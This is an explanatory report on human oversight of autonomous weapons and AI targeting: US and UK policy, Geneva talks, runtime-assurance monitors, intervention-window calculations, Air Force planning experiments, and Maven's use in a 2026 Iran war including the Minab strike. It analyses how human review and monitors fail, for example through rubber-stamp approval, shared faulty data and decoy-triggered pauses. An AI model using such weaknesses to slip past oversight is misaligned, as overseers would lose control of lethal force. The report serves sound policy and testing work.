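Two accidents show that the choice of mode doesn't by itself ensure safety. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile. A nearby frigate's Phalanx gun, operating automatically, fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the Missouri without hurting anyone. By then, only a limit on the gun's field of fire or a different mode could have helped. In June 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both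 crew members ejected safely, and investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's reach.

Testers therefore have to treat each mode as a separate division of tasks between the crew and the automation. Passing a trial in semi-automatic mode does not show that a crew can supervise the automatic mode, or that its members will notice which mode a colleague has selected.

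### What Directive 3000.09 lets a tester check

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, applies to the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and neither did the 2012 version. In 2021, when the earlier version was in force, Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called him "simply wrong".

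The directive requires weapons to let the people who command and operate them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who determines it. Testers can't measure appropriateness directly, so the program first has to translate it into something they can test, such as a rule that the operator must have seen both the label and the camera picture before the gun fires. Other requirements in the directive are much easier to turn into trials. The trials in this table are invented.

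| Requirement | Possible trial at the base |
|---|---|
| Complete engagements within the time and area the commander and operator intend, or else terminate them or obtain more operator input | Fly a target drone out of the permitted area just after the announcement and see whether the gun still fires |
| Clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform | Freeze the console at unexpected moments and ask the operator what the gun will do next |
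| Give transparent feedback on the system's status | Blind the camera without warning and time how long the operator takes to notice |
| Provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions | Tell operators to switch off automatic firing at peak, and record their errors and times |

A gun that terminates an engagement requires nothing from anyone, but one that requests operator input adds a task when workload is at its peak. The designer must also decide what the gun does if the operator doesn't respond. Under the directive, it may not continue the engagement without a response, so the tester should deliberately ignore the request and confirm that the gun waits.

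The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to these weapons, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This requires a working control and an operator who recognises that the behaviour is unintended. A trial in which the test director says "switch it off now" measures the speed of the procedure but not the operator's recognition, so the team also needs some trials in which the software shows unintended behaviour and nobody warns the operator.

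Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before a unit receives them. The base's gun probably doesn't, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied installations against sudden or saturation attacks and select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The exemption removes the senior review but not the testing requirements. It also depends on operator supervision, so it would be hard to argue that the exemption still applied if the gun were designed to keep firing after it lost contact with the console.

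The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Testers would then be involved earlier. By the time an operator sees a target on an approval screen, other software may already have rejected the evidence that it was a mistake.

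### Revisions and additions up to December 2026

The Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the directive's latest update to January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to issue it and required annual reviews afterwards. No updated text appears to have been published by early December, but the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. A 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress of changes to the directive, not the public.

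The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Public documents do not show whether anyone has used that power. The base's gun is probably already exempt from the senior review, so a waiver would make little difference to it.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official was describing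 present practice, but a console designed from one would differ from a console designed from the other.

The most direct change for counter-drone weapons came in a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must now treat delays in approving such equipment as operational risks. The department's announcement (*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer) adds that the armed services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and that the memo does not change the rules on operational use. Hegseth issued a corrected version dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled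 counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrections concern which lawyers handle the reviews.

A tester at the base would need to know what counts as a material change. In the invented example, the software labelled some large birds "hostile" after an update. That update might look like a routine improvement, but it changes what the operator is likely to veto. The test team should have its evidence ready, because the memo also requires officials to record their reasons when they refuse a request to use counter-drone equipment.

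Some members of Congress want a firmer rule. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that in July three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which would have people make the final decision when the military uses lethal force. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had made a similar request in June. The group's main complaint, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote.

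### British policy and the talks in Geneva

Britain's nearest equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). It covers all military AI, from office software to weapons, and makes named senior officers responsible for applying the ministry's ethical principles. British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording is about as vague as the American wording, and neither country's document specifies how many seconds an operator should have to veto an action. The American directive gives testers more specific things to check on the console, but JSP 936 makes it easier to identify the officer accountable for how tasks are allocated.

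International talks have moved slowly in the same direction under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2025, a group of government experts discussed drafts that called for context-appropriate human judgement and control, with limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. The base's commander sets similar limits before a shift.

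The experts met twice in 2026. Delegations were still sharply divided in March, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). But news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reports that by early September 128 states had agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. The text sets out elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether that instrument would be legally binding.

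In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations called for the treaty's review conference in November to agree a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to continue work for two more years, which Anews notes fell short of opening negotiations on binding rules. A tester therefore has no new treaty requirement to check, but existing humanitarian law still applies, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. An intervention point is one way to carry out those duties.

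### When the machine overrides the person

Automation can also take over from the operator. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. The US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, developed it for pilots who lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long. The Air Force began installing it in its F-16s in 2014.

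The system tracks the aircraft's position and stores a map of the terrain. Many times a second, it predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. It compares this escape path with the ground ahead, plus a safety margin. As long as the path clears the ground, the system does not intervene. When the margin is almost gone, it flies the escape manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Two markers on the pilot's display move towards each other as the manoeuvre approaches, and the pilot can override it.

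The collision-avoidance system's designers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch the system off if it kept pulling them out of valleys. It therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. As a result, it may not prevent every crash, for instance when the stored map is wrong.

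During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived at more than 600 knots. His instructor radioed him to recover, but the student couldn't hear. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten F-16s. The evidence for this is strong because recordings from several cases show an unresponsive pilot and an aircraft heading for the ground, though the count comes from organisations that developed and bought the system.

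The case for letting software take over from a person is strongest in situations like those the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) handles. The pilot can't act in time, delay is worse than an unnecessary climb, and engineers can test whether a given manoeuvre clears a given hill.

Its general form is runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a safe behaviour when the system is about to exceed its limits. In the F-16 the complex controller is the pilot, but more often it is software that nobody can test in every situation. The monitor and the safe behaviour can be much simpler than the controller, so engineers can check them far more thoroughly. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems includes runtime assurance among its methods for carrying out tests. A team can use it to try immature software on a range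 while the monitor keeps the vehicle inside the boundary.

At the base, a monitor could stop the gun from firing into the no-fire area over the road. It has to act before the barrel reaches the edge:

stopping angle = turning speed × (time between checks + time to cut off firing) + safety margin

Suppose the gun turns at 40 degrees a second, the monitor checks its direction every 0.05 seconds, and cutting off the firing circuit takes 0.1 seconds. With a margin of 2 degrees, the monitor must act 40 × 0.15 + 2 = 8 degrees before the boundary. If the designer slows the gun to 10 degrees a second near the boundary, the angle falls to 3.5 degrees and the gun can defend more of the sky.

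This monitor would enforce the commander's limits without needing the operator's attention. It wouldn't recognise a friendly drone that had strayed outside the no-fire area, and it would enforce an outdated boundary, much as the Predator at Nogales carried an outdated altitude in its lost-link instructions. For an F-16, climbing away from the ground is nearly always safe, but a gun that holds fire may let an attacker through. Someone therefore has to choose the weapon's safe behaviour for each mission, and a tester should ask who chose it.

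### Whether an approval step shows control

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on 16 September 2026 on the human-rights and humanitarian implications of military AI, the subject given in its official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Several witnesses argued that a person can formally make the final decision without controlling it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said in testimony reported by Military Times that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that the person approving a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation, and that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

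Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that this compression can make it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real discernment before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to pay less attention to how autonomous a system is and more to whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said that a small change in the input to a system that relies on statistical inference can produce a very different output. An operator who has seen the system handle one target correctly may therefore be unable to predict how it will handle the next.

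Just Security, a law and policy publication, similarly argues that oversight can become a formality when operators defer to the machine. The causes of this undue trust are covered in the discussion of missed errors. Human Rights Watch (2026) goes further, calling for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until rules and safeguards are in place.

The first argument for requiring an operator's approval, rather than only allowing a veto, is that the system does not fire if the operator is confused, absent or cut off by a lost link. With a veto, it would fire in those cases. An operator who approves most recommendations can still refuse one because of information the software lacks, such as a phone call from a neighbouring unit. Approval also identifies a person whom an inquiry can question, though that helps only if the person had a real chance to refuse.

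The hearing opened with a story that supports human judgement. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A rule that treated gunfire as hostile would have classed them as attackers. Ellison could see the man's face directly, he had a moment to interpret it, and his soldiers obeyed him. An operator approving a recommendation on a screen can exercise that kind of judgement only if the display shows evidence as informative as the man's face, and most displays show summaries.

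Both sides are arguing about conditions that a tester can examine. At the base, checking a track takes 8 seconds. If the log from the approval zone shows operators approving shots 2 seconds after the software first displays a target, they cannot have made the full check. If they take 8 seconds but refuse none of the wrong targets the test team planted, the time alone hasn't helped them catch errors. A team could reasonably count approval as a safeguard if operators had the information they needed, refused most of the planted errors and approved genuine threats in time. The team would also have to repeat the trial at peak load.

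Evidence from real operations is scarcer. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the commission that the Pentagon should collect data on whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets. He also warned against blaming AI for every problem, because commanders decide in advance how much civilian harm they will accept. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. Such a record might clarify a case described by Military Times, the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 168 people. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped identify the school as a target. The Pentagon had not released its findings at the time of the hearing.

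## When the machine decides faster than a person can monitor

An operator on the loop can stop a wrong engagement only if the whole response fits inside the intervention window. The response begins when the operator notices the problem and ends when the stop signal takes effect:

time to notice + understand + decide + act + transmit < intervention window

The table divides up the 8 seconds that the operator at the invented base needs when the software has labelled a friendly drone hostile.

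| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator hears the announcement and finds the track on the screen | 1.5 |
| Understand | The operator compares the label with the camera picture and the list of friendly flights | 4.0 |
| Decide | The operator concludes that the gun should not fire | 1.5 |
| Act | The operator reaches for the stop button and presses it | 0.7 |
| Transmit | The signal reaches the gun and takes effect | 0.3 |
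| Total | | 8.0 |

The gun fires 6 seconds after the announcement, but the operator's signal takes 8 seconds to arrive. A closer button and a faster link can't make up the 2 seconds, because acting and transmitting take only 1 second in total. Understanding the situation takes 4 seconds. Showing the planned routes of friendly flights beside the track on the screen might cut that to 2, but the signal would still arrive only as the gun fires.

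Operators who know this may learn to press stop at every announcement and check afterwards, since noticing, pressing and transmitting take only 2.5 seconds. This protects friendly drones, but it turns the veto into an approval step that nobody designed and gives every hostile drone extra seconds to approach.

### The share of errors stopped in time

Response times vary between operators and from one attempt to the next. They tend to bunch around a typical value, with a long tail of slow responses, and statisticians often describe that shape with a lognormal distribution. It needs two numbers, the median time and a measure of spread, which is the standard deviation of the times' logarithms. Suppose trials at the base give a median of 8 seconds and a spread of 0.4. The share of responses that arrive in time is:

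share in time = Φ(ln(window ÷ median) ÷ spread)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For the 6-second window, ln(6 ÷ 8) is −0.29. Dividing by 0.4 gives −0.72, and about 24 per cent of the curve lies below that.

| Intervention window (seconds) | Responses in time |
|---|---|
| 6 | 24% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 12 | 84% |
| 16 | 96% |

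If the window equals the median response time, the stop signal reaches the gun too late half the time. For 95 per cent of signals to arrive in time, the base would need a window of about 15 seconds, nearly twice the median. The distribution also shows that operators beat the 6-second window about one time in four, whereas the simple sum suggested they would always be late. A demonstration with one quick operator and a handful of engagements could therefore look like proof that supervision works.

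These shares apply only if the operator always recognises the error. If operators recognise 70 per cent of wrong labels, the base stops 0.24 × 0.7, or about 17 per cent, of wrong engagements with a 6-second window and about 59 per cent with a 12-second one. This multiplication is valid only if quick responses are as accurate as slow ones. Since people who hurry may recognise fewer errors, a tester should measure recognition among the responses made before the deadline.

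### One fast decision, many decisions and chain reactions

People who call a machine "too fast" may mean any of three different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The base's 6-second window is too short for a single decision, even when the operator has nothing else to do.

An operator can also face too many decisions at once, even if each is slow enough to supervise by itself. Suppose the base lengthens the window to 12 seconds. If an announcement appears while the operator still needs 4 seconds to finish another check, 8 seconds remain for the new one, and the chance of responding in time falls from 84 to 50 per cent. It falls further with more tracks waiting. A second operator would shorten the queue but would not help when a single decision is too fast, because each operator would still need about 8 seconds to respond.

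The third problem arises when machines react to each other. For example, a neighbouring unit's interceptor drones might launch automatically whenever the base's gun fires, to catch anything the gun misses. If the base's software labels two of the interceptors hostile, it fires again, which launches more interceptors. Each machine is following its rules, and an operator who vetoes one engagement doesn't break the cycle. Testing the base's system alone would never reveal this problem.

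During the financial-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs bought and sold more than 27,000 stock-index futures contracts in 14 seconds, largely with each other, and ended with only about 200 more than they had started with, according to the two US market regulators. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for 5 seconds, and prices steadied soon afterwards. No trader could have followed each trade, but a rule that stopped everyone at once worked. A military version would be harder to design because it couldn't pause the enemy's machines.

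### The Air Force's planning experiments

The most detailed public measurements of the gap between human and machine speed concern planning rather than firing. In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams, mostly from companies, build tools for individual steps in battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Military crews then work through simulated problems with and without the tools. In May 2026 a larger version called MASH combined three of those steps.

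| Experiment | Task | People without the tools | With the tools | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permitted | Baseline | Decisions seven times as fast | Similar to people's |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Choose a weapon for each target | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Similar to people's, but some plans unworkable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draw up complete courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% valid | Under 1 minute; 97% valid for the best tool | As shown |
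| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking, by one captain's estimate | 5 or 6 taskings in that time | Analysis still under way |

The DASH-1 result comes from an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The crews worked first without the tools and then with them, on similar but not identical scenarios, so practice may explain some of the gain. Operators also helped the developers refine the tools during the sprint, which later users won't have done.

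According to figures Major General Robert Claude gave reporters, the software in DASH-2 drafted plans about 400 times as fast as the staff did (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That comparison covers only the drafting. If an officer needs one minute to review each of the ten machine plans, the job takes just over 10 minutes instead of 16, which saves little more than a third of the total time. The seven-fold gain in DASH-1 is probably a better guide to what a unit would notice, because it was measured with people and software deciding together.

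Claude also said that some of the plans would not have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A reviewer could easily miss that error, because every item in the plan looks reasonable until someone checks the weather. The official account, Henley's (2025) *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, is more positive. It reports that the software was as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

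Both descriptions can be true, because people also produce bad plans. But the same error rate is harder to manage at higher volume. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would not be, and an officer spending 10 seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to review all 6,000.

The most striking figures come from DASH-3, where 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid, against 48 per cent of people's, according to Henley (2026) in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. These figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately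 put the crews under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems involving space, cyber and naval forces, though most had trained for air operations. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data beforehand so that its software could read it.

Weather was also largely missing from DASH-3. Staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that the tools had stopped making the kind of error Claude described.

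Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can carry out. If software performed each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, about 67 per cent of plans would be free of error. MASH began to join the steps. In the sequence Henley described in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one tool recommends actions against a target, another ranks the weapons or other means of carrying them out, and a third adds the supporting forces. If the first tool recommends the wrong action, the other two may still produce a competent plan for carrying it out.

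Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early MASH data resembled the earlier results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Another DASH experiment followed in July 2026, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no times or error rates for it. The Air Force has made a good case that software drafts plans much faster than people, but its published accounts don't show how many of the software's bad plans the crews caught. A tester would need to know that before relying on human review.

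### Targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity. In March the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. These statements describe who had authority, but not how many people reviewed targets or how long each review took.

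The main tool was the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that it combines feeds from satellites, drones and other sources on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets on it. An operator can select one, compare aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. It also cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000.

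CSIS adds that Maven can speed up targeting without losing analytical rigour, but its figures cover output and staffing, not errors. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each handles about a hundred times as many targets. That may be safe if the software has removed only clerical work, such as copying coordinates between systems, but it is much less safe if some of the missing 1,980 people also noticed mistakes.

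Press reports claim more than the officials do. The News (2026), reprinting a Washington Post story based on three unnamed people, reports that Maven helped to find and prioritise targets in real time. According to The Decoder's summary of that story and one in the Guardian, the system, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess whether a strike was legal. If the last claim is right, the same software may have given a reviewer both a target and an argument that striking it was lawful.

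An opinion article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This figure is the average interval between strikes and doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision. With 20 teams working in parallel, each would have had almost 29 minutes per target, and staff can also review targets before a war starts. The article is right that the pace would strain a review process designed for far fewer strikes, but the actual time per target remains unknown. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, also describes the degree of human oversight in Iran as unclear.

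The strike on the school in Minab shows how tempo can matter. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises Bloomberg's September 2026 report on an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Officials blamed faulty intelligence, dated imagery and heavy dependence on AI. They said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. Some of the command's personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

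The site of the Minab school had once been part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. It adds that the available reporting doesn't establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. RUSI attributes the strike to human error, specifically a lack of diligence with old data.

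A short review leaves no time to consult anything the software hasn't already put on the screen. In this case, satellite images showed a playground and separate entrances, but someone needed time to look at them. Slowing the process down would not have corrected the database, and a reviewer with an hour could still have approved the target after checking it against the same outdated entry.

### Drone operations in Ukraine

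Ukraine is automating partly for speed and partly for survival. The Cipher Brief opinion article comparing Avengers and Octopus reports that front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants to move operators off the battlefield, with full drone autonomy as the ultimate goal. Officials credited drones with more than 80 per cent of enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025.

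Those official figures show how much Ukraine depends on drones but not how often a drone selected its own target. Remote control can protect operators without letting the machine make any decisions. In late 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations and reloaded them every 48 hours.

According to the article, cheap drones and AI-driven target identification have cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it from days to minutes. The change affects the two systems differently. People who validate Avengers' suggestions mainly face too many decisions at once, while Octopus makes each decision within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to monitor even one. The article doesn't measure how often Ukrainian reviewers catch errors.

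### What the remedies cost

When a machine decides too fast for a person to monitor, people can exercise their judgement beforehand, as the base's commander does by setting limits before the shift. The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine recommends a short written statement for each type of mission, setting out where people are in, on or out of the loop and what the force accepts in return in speed, survivability and escalation risk. It would require a person's approval only for slow, high-stakes decisions.

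The drawback of rules made in advance is that people judge a type of case without seeing the particular one. *War on the Rocks* gives an example that would be hard to write into a rule. An enemy commander is a lawful target, but he is staying near a cultural site, taking part in secret ceasefire talks, and about to leave for an unknown destination. In British targeting practice, a legal adviser advises on whether the force could strike and a policy adviser on whether it should. Rules made in advance can answer much of the legal question, but the policy question may depend on something that happened that morning.

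A longer delay helps when a single decision is too fast for a person to monitor. At the base, doubling the veto period from 6 to 12 seconds raises timely responses from 24 to 84 per cent, but a drone flying at 40 metres a second gets 240 metres closer in the extra time. Suppose the software can identify drones only within 1,000 metres and the gun must hit them at least 300 metres out. A drone at that speed takes 17.5 seconds to cross those 700 metres, so a 12-second delay fits. A drone at 100 metres a second takes 7 seconds, so the same delay is too long.

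The software could announce targets sooner, but it would have less data on each drone's flight and would probably make more mistakes. A better design might calculate the last safe moment to fire at each drone and wait until then, as the F-16's ground-collision system does before pulling up. The operator would have longer to veto firing at a slow drone than at a fast one. However, none of these delays reduces the number of tracks, so an overloaded operator would still fall behind.

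A commander can reduce the number of decisions an operator has to make by letting the gun fire without supervision in a limited area or at limited types of target. Suppose half the tracks are small quadcopters approaching over an empty field where friendly units never fly, and the commander lets the gun engage small quadcopters there without supervision. The operator then has 3 tracks a minute to check instead of 6, and by the earlier queueing formula the average wait falls from 16 seconds to 2.7. But the operator's check would no longer protect a friendly drone that strayed over the field. An enemy who discovers the boundary can also attack from outside it, where the gun still has to give the operator time to check. And because the gun would be unsupervised over the field, it might lose the Pentagon's exemption for supervised defensive weapons.

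A force can also review a sample. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding at least one error in n randomly chosen decisions is:

chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2 per cent of a tool's decisions are wrong, a reviewer who examines 50 at random has a 64 per cent chance of finding an error, and one who examines 150 has a 95 per cent chance. A reviewer who can recognise errors could therefore learn quite quickly whether a tool that has produced 6,000 plans has a serious fault. But checking a sample does almost nothing to correct errors in the remaining decisions, so it suits draft plans, which people can discard, far better than strikes. Reviewers may prevent more harm by examining the riskiest decisions instead of a random sample, but they then can't use the result to estimate the error rate for the rest.

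The last remedy is to have a second machine monitor the first. The second machine can keep up with any speed and, as in runtime assurance, switch the first to a safe behaviour. After Minab came to light, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. *War on the Rocks* proposes a "live red team", AI that continually challenges targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

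A monitor helps most when it fails in different circumstances from the software it checks. Suppose the base's software is wrong in 2 per cent of engagements and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those errors, leaving uncaught errors in 0.2 per cent of engagements. If half the errors come from an outdated flight list that both programs use, the monitor can't catch those, and the uncaught error rate rises to 1.1 per cent, more than five times as high. A monitor that detected radio beacons on friendly drones would help more than another program reading the same list. Each false alarm also either holds back a justified shot or gives the operator another thing to check.

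To catch chain reactions, the monitor needs to watch the pattern across systems. It could pause automatic fire if the base announced more than, say, ten engagements in 20 seconds, as the futures exchange's safeguard paused trading. An enemy could then trigger the pause with eleven cheap decoys, so the commander has to decide whether that risk is worse than a runaway exchange of fire.

### Whether human review is a disadvantage

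Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues for machine speed. AI can cut the time for observing and interpreting almost to nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person has to decide. An enemy that leaves the decision to machines can act several times before the reply to its first action arrives, so a review step can be a handicap as well as a safeguard.

The article starts with cyber operations, where the evidence is easier to count. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall below an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. If defenders take a day to approve a repair that software wrote in minutes,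 attackers may already be inside the network.

Those figures measure the attackers' speed, but not how much of the defenders' delay comes from human review rather than from testing a repair and installing it on thousands of machines. Defenders can often undo a bad repair, so fast automatic action is more acceptable in defending a network than in firing a gun. The article notes this difference and doesn't argue for rushing to full autonomy in lethal decisions.

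The article's hardest challenge is that a reviewer who repeats all the software's work loses most of the time it saved, while one who doesn't may contribute nothing. But checking can be much quicker than producing. An officer doesn't need 16 minutes to see that a plan relies on an infrared sensor under heavy cloud, and the base's operator can learn from one phone call that a drone is friendly. The article accepts that reviewers in some workflows catch errors that the software is bad at recognising, so the dilemma is a good reason to find out which workflows those are.

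*War on the Rocks* argues against speed without review, but accepts that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at this tempo. It argues that restraint holds alliances together and sustains public consent, so a force that drops its safeguards to win a tactical exchange may lose something more valuable. A strike can be lawful and still end ceasefire talks or turn an ally away. The article also argues that militaries could find it harder to learn from mistakes. After a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. They could not do this for a target that software had chosen in a way nobody can trace.

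Speed also multiplies errors. If a database entry is wrong, a slow process may lead to one wrong strike before someone discovers the fault, but a fast one may lead to many. The legal duty to take feasible precautions is another reason for review. In September 2026 a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was part of the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its finding isn't binding, but it shows that an inquiry is unlikely to accept the software's speed as an excuse.

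The two articles disagree less than their positions suggest. Both argue for human judgement where it has a real effect, and against a reviewer who only presses a button. They differ on how much is lost by deciding more slowly, which depends on the target. An attack drone reaches the base within seconds, but a building stays where it is. A commander may still want to strike many buildings at once, before the enemy can move people or weapons out of them, but the need for surprise has to justify any checks skipped to achieve it. For a fixed site that has been in a database for years, staff can usually do much of the checking before the first aircraft takes off.

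## Why operators with enough time still miss machine errors

A longer intervention window helps only if the operator notices the error. Suppose the screen at a base labels a friendly survey drone "hostile" for a full minute before the software announces an engagement. Checking the label takes 8 seconds, but the operator may still fail to stop the gun from firing. After hours of correct labels, the operator may have stopped looking closely, lost track of which aircraft are in the air, come to trust the labels too much, or forgotten how to tell one drone from another on camera. Researchers have studied these failures separately, and a remedy for one may do little for another.

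### Fading attention on long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators hunting submarines could keep watch before they began to miss contacts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to measure this, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key each time.

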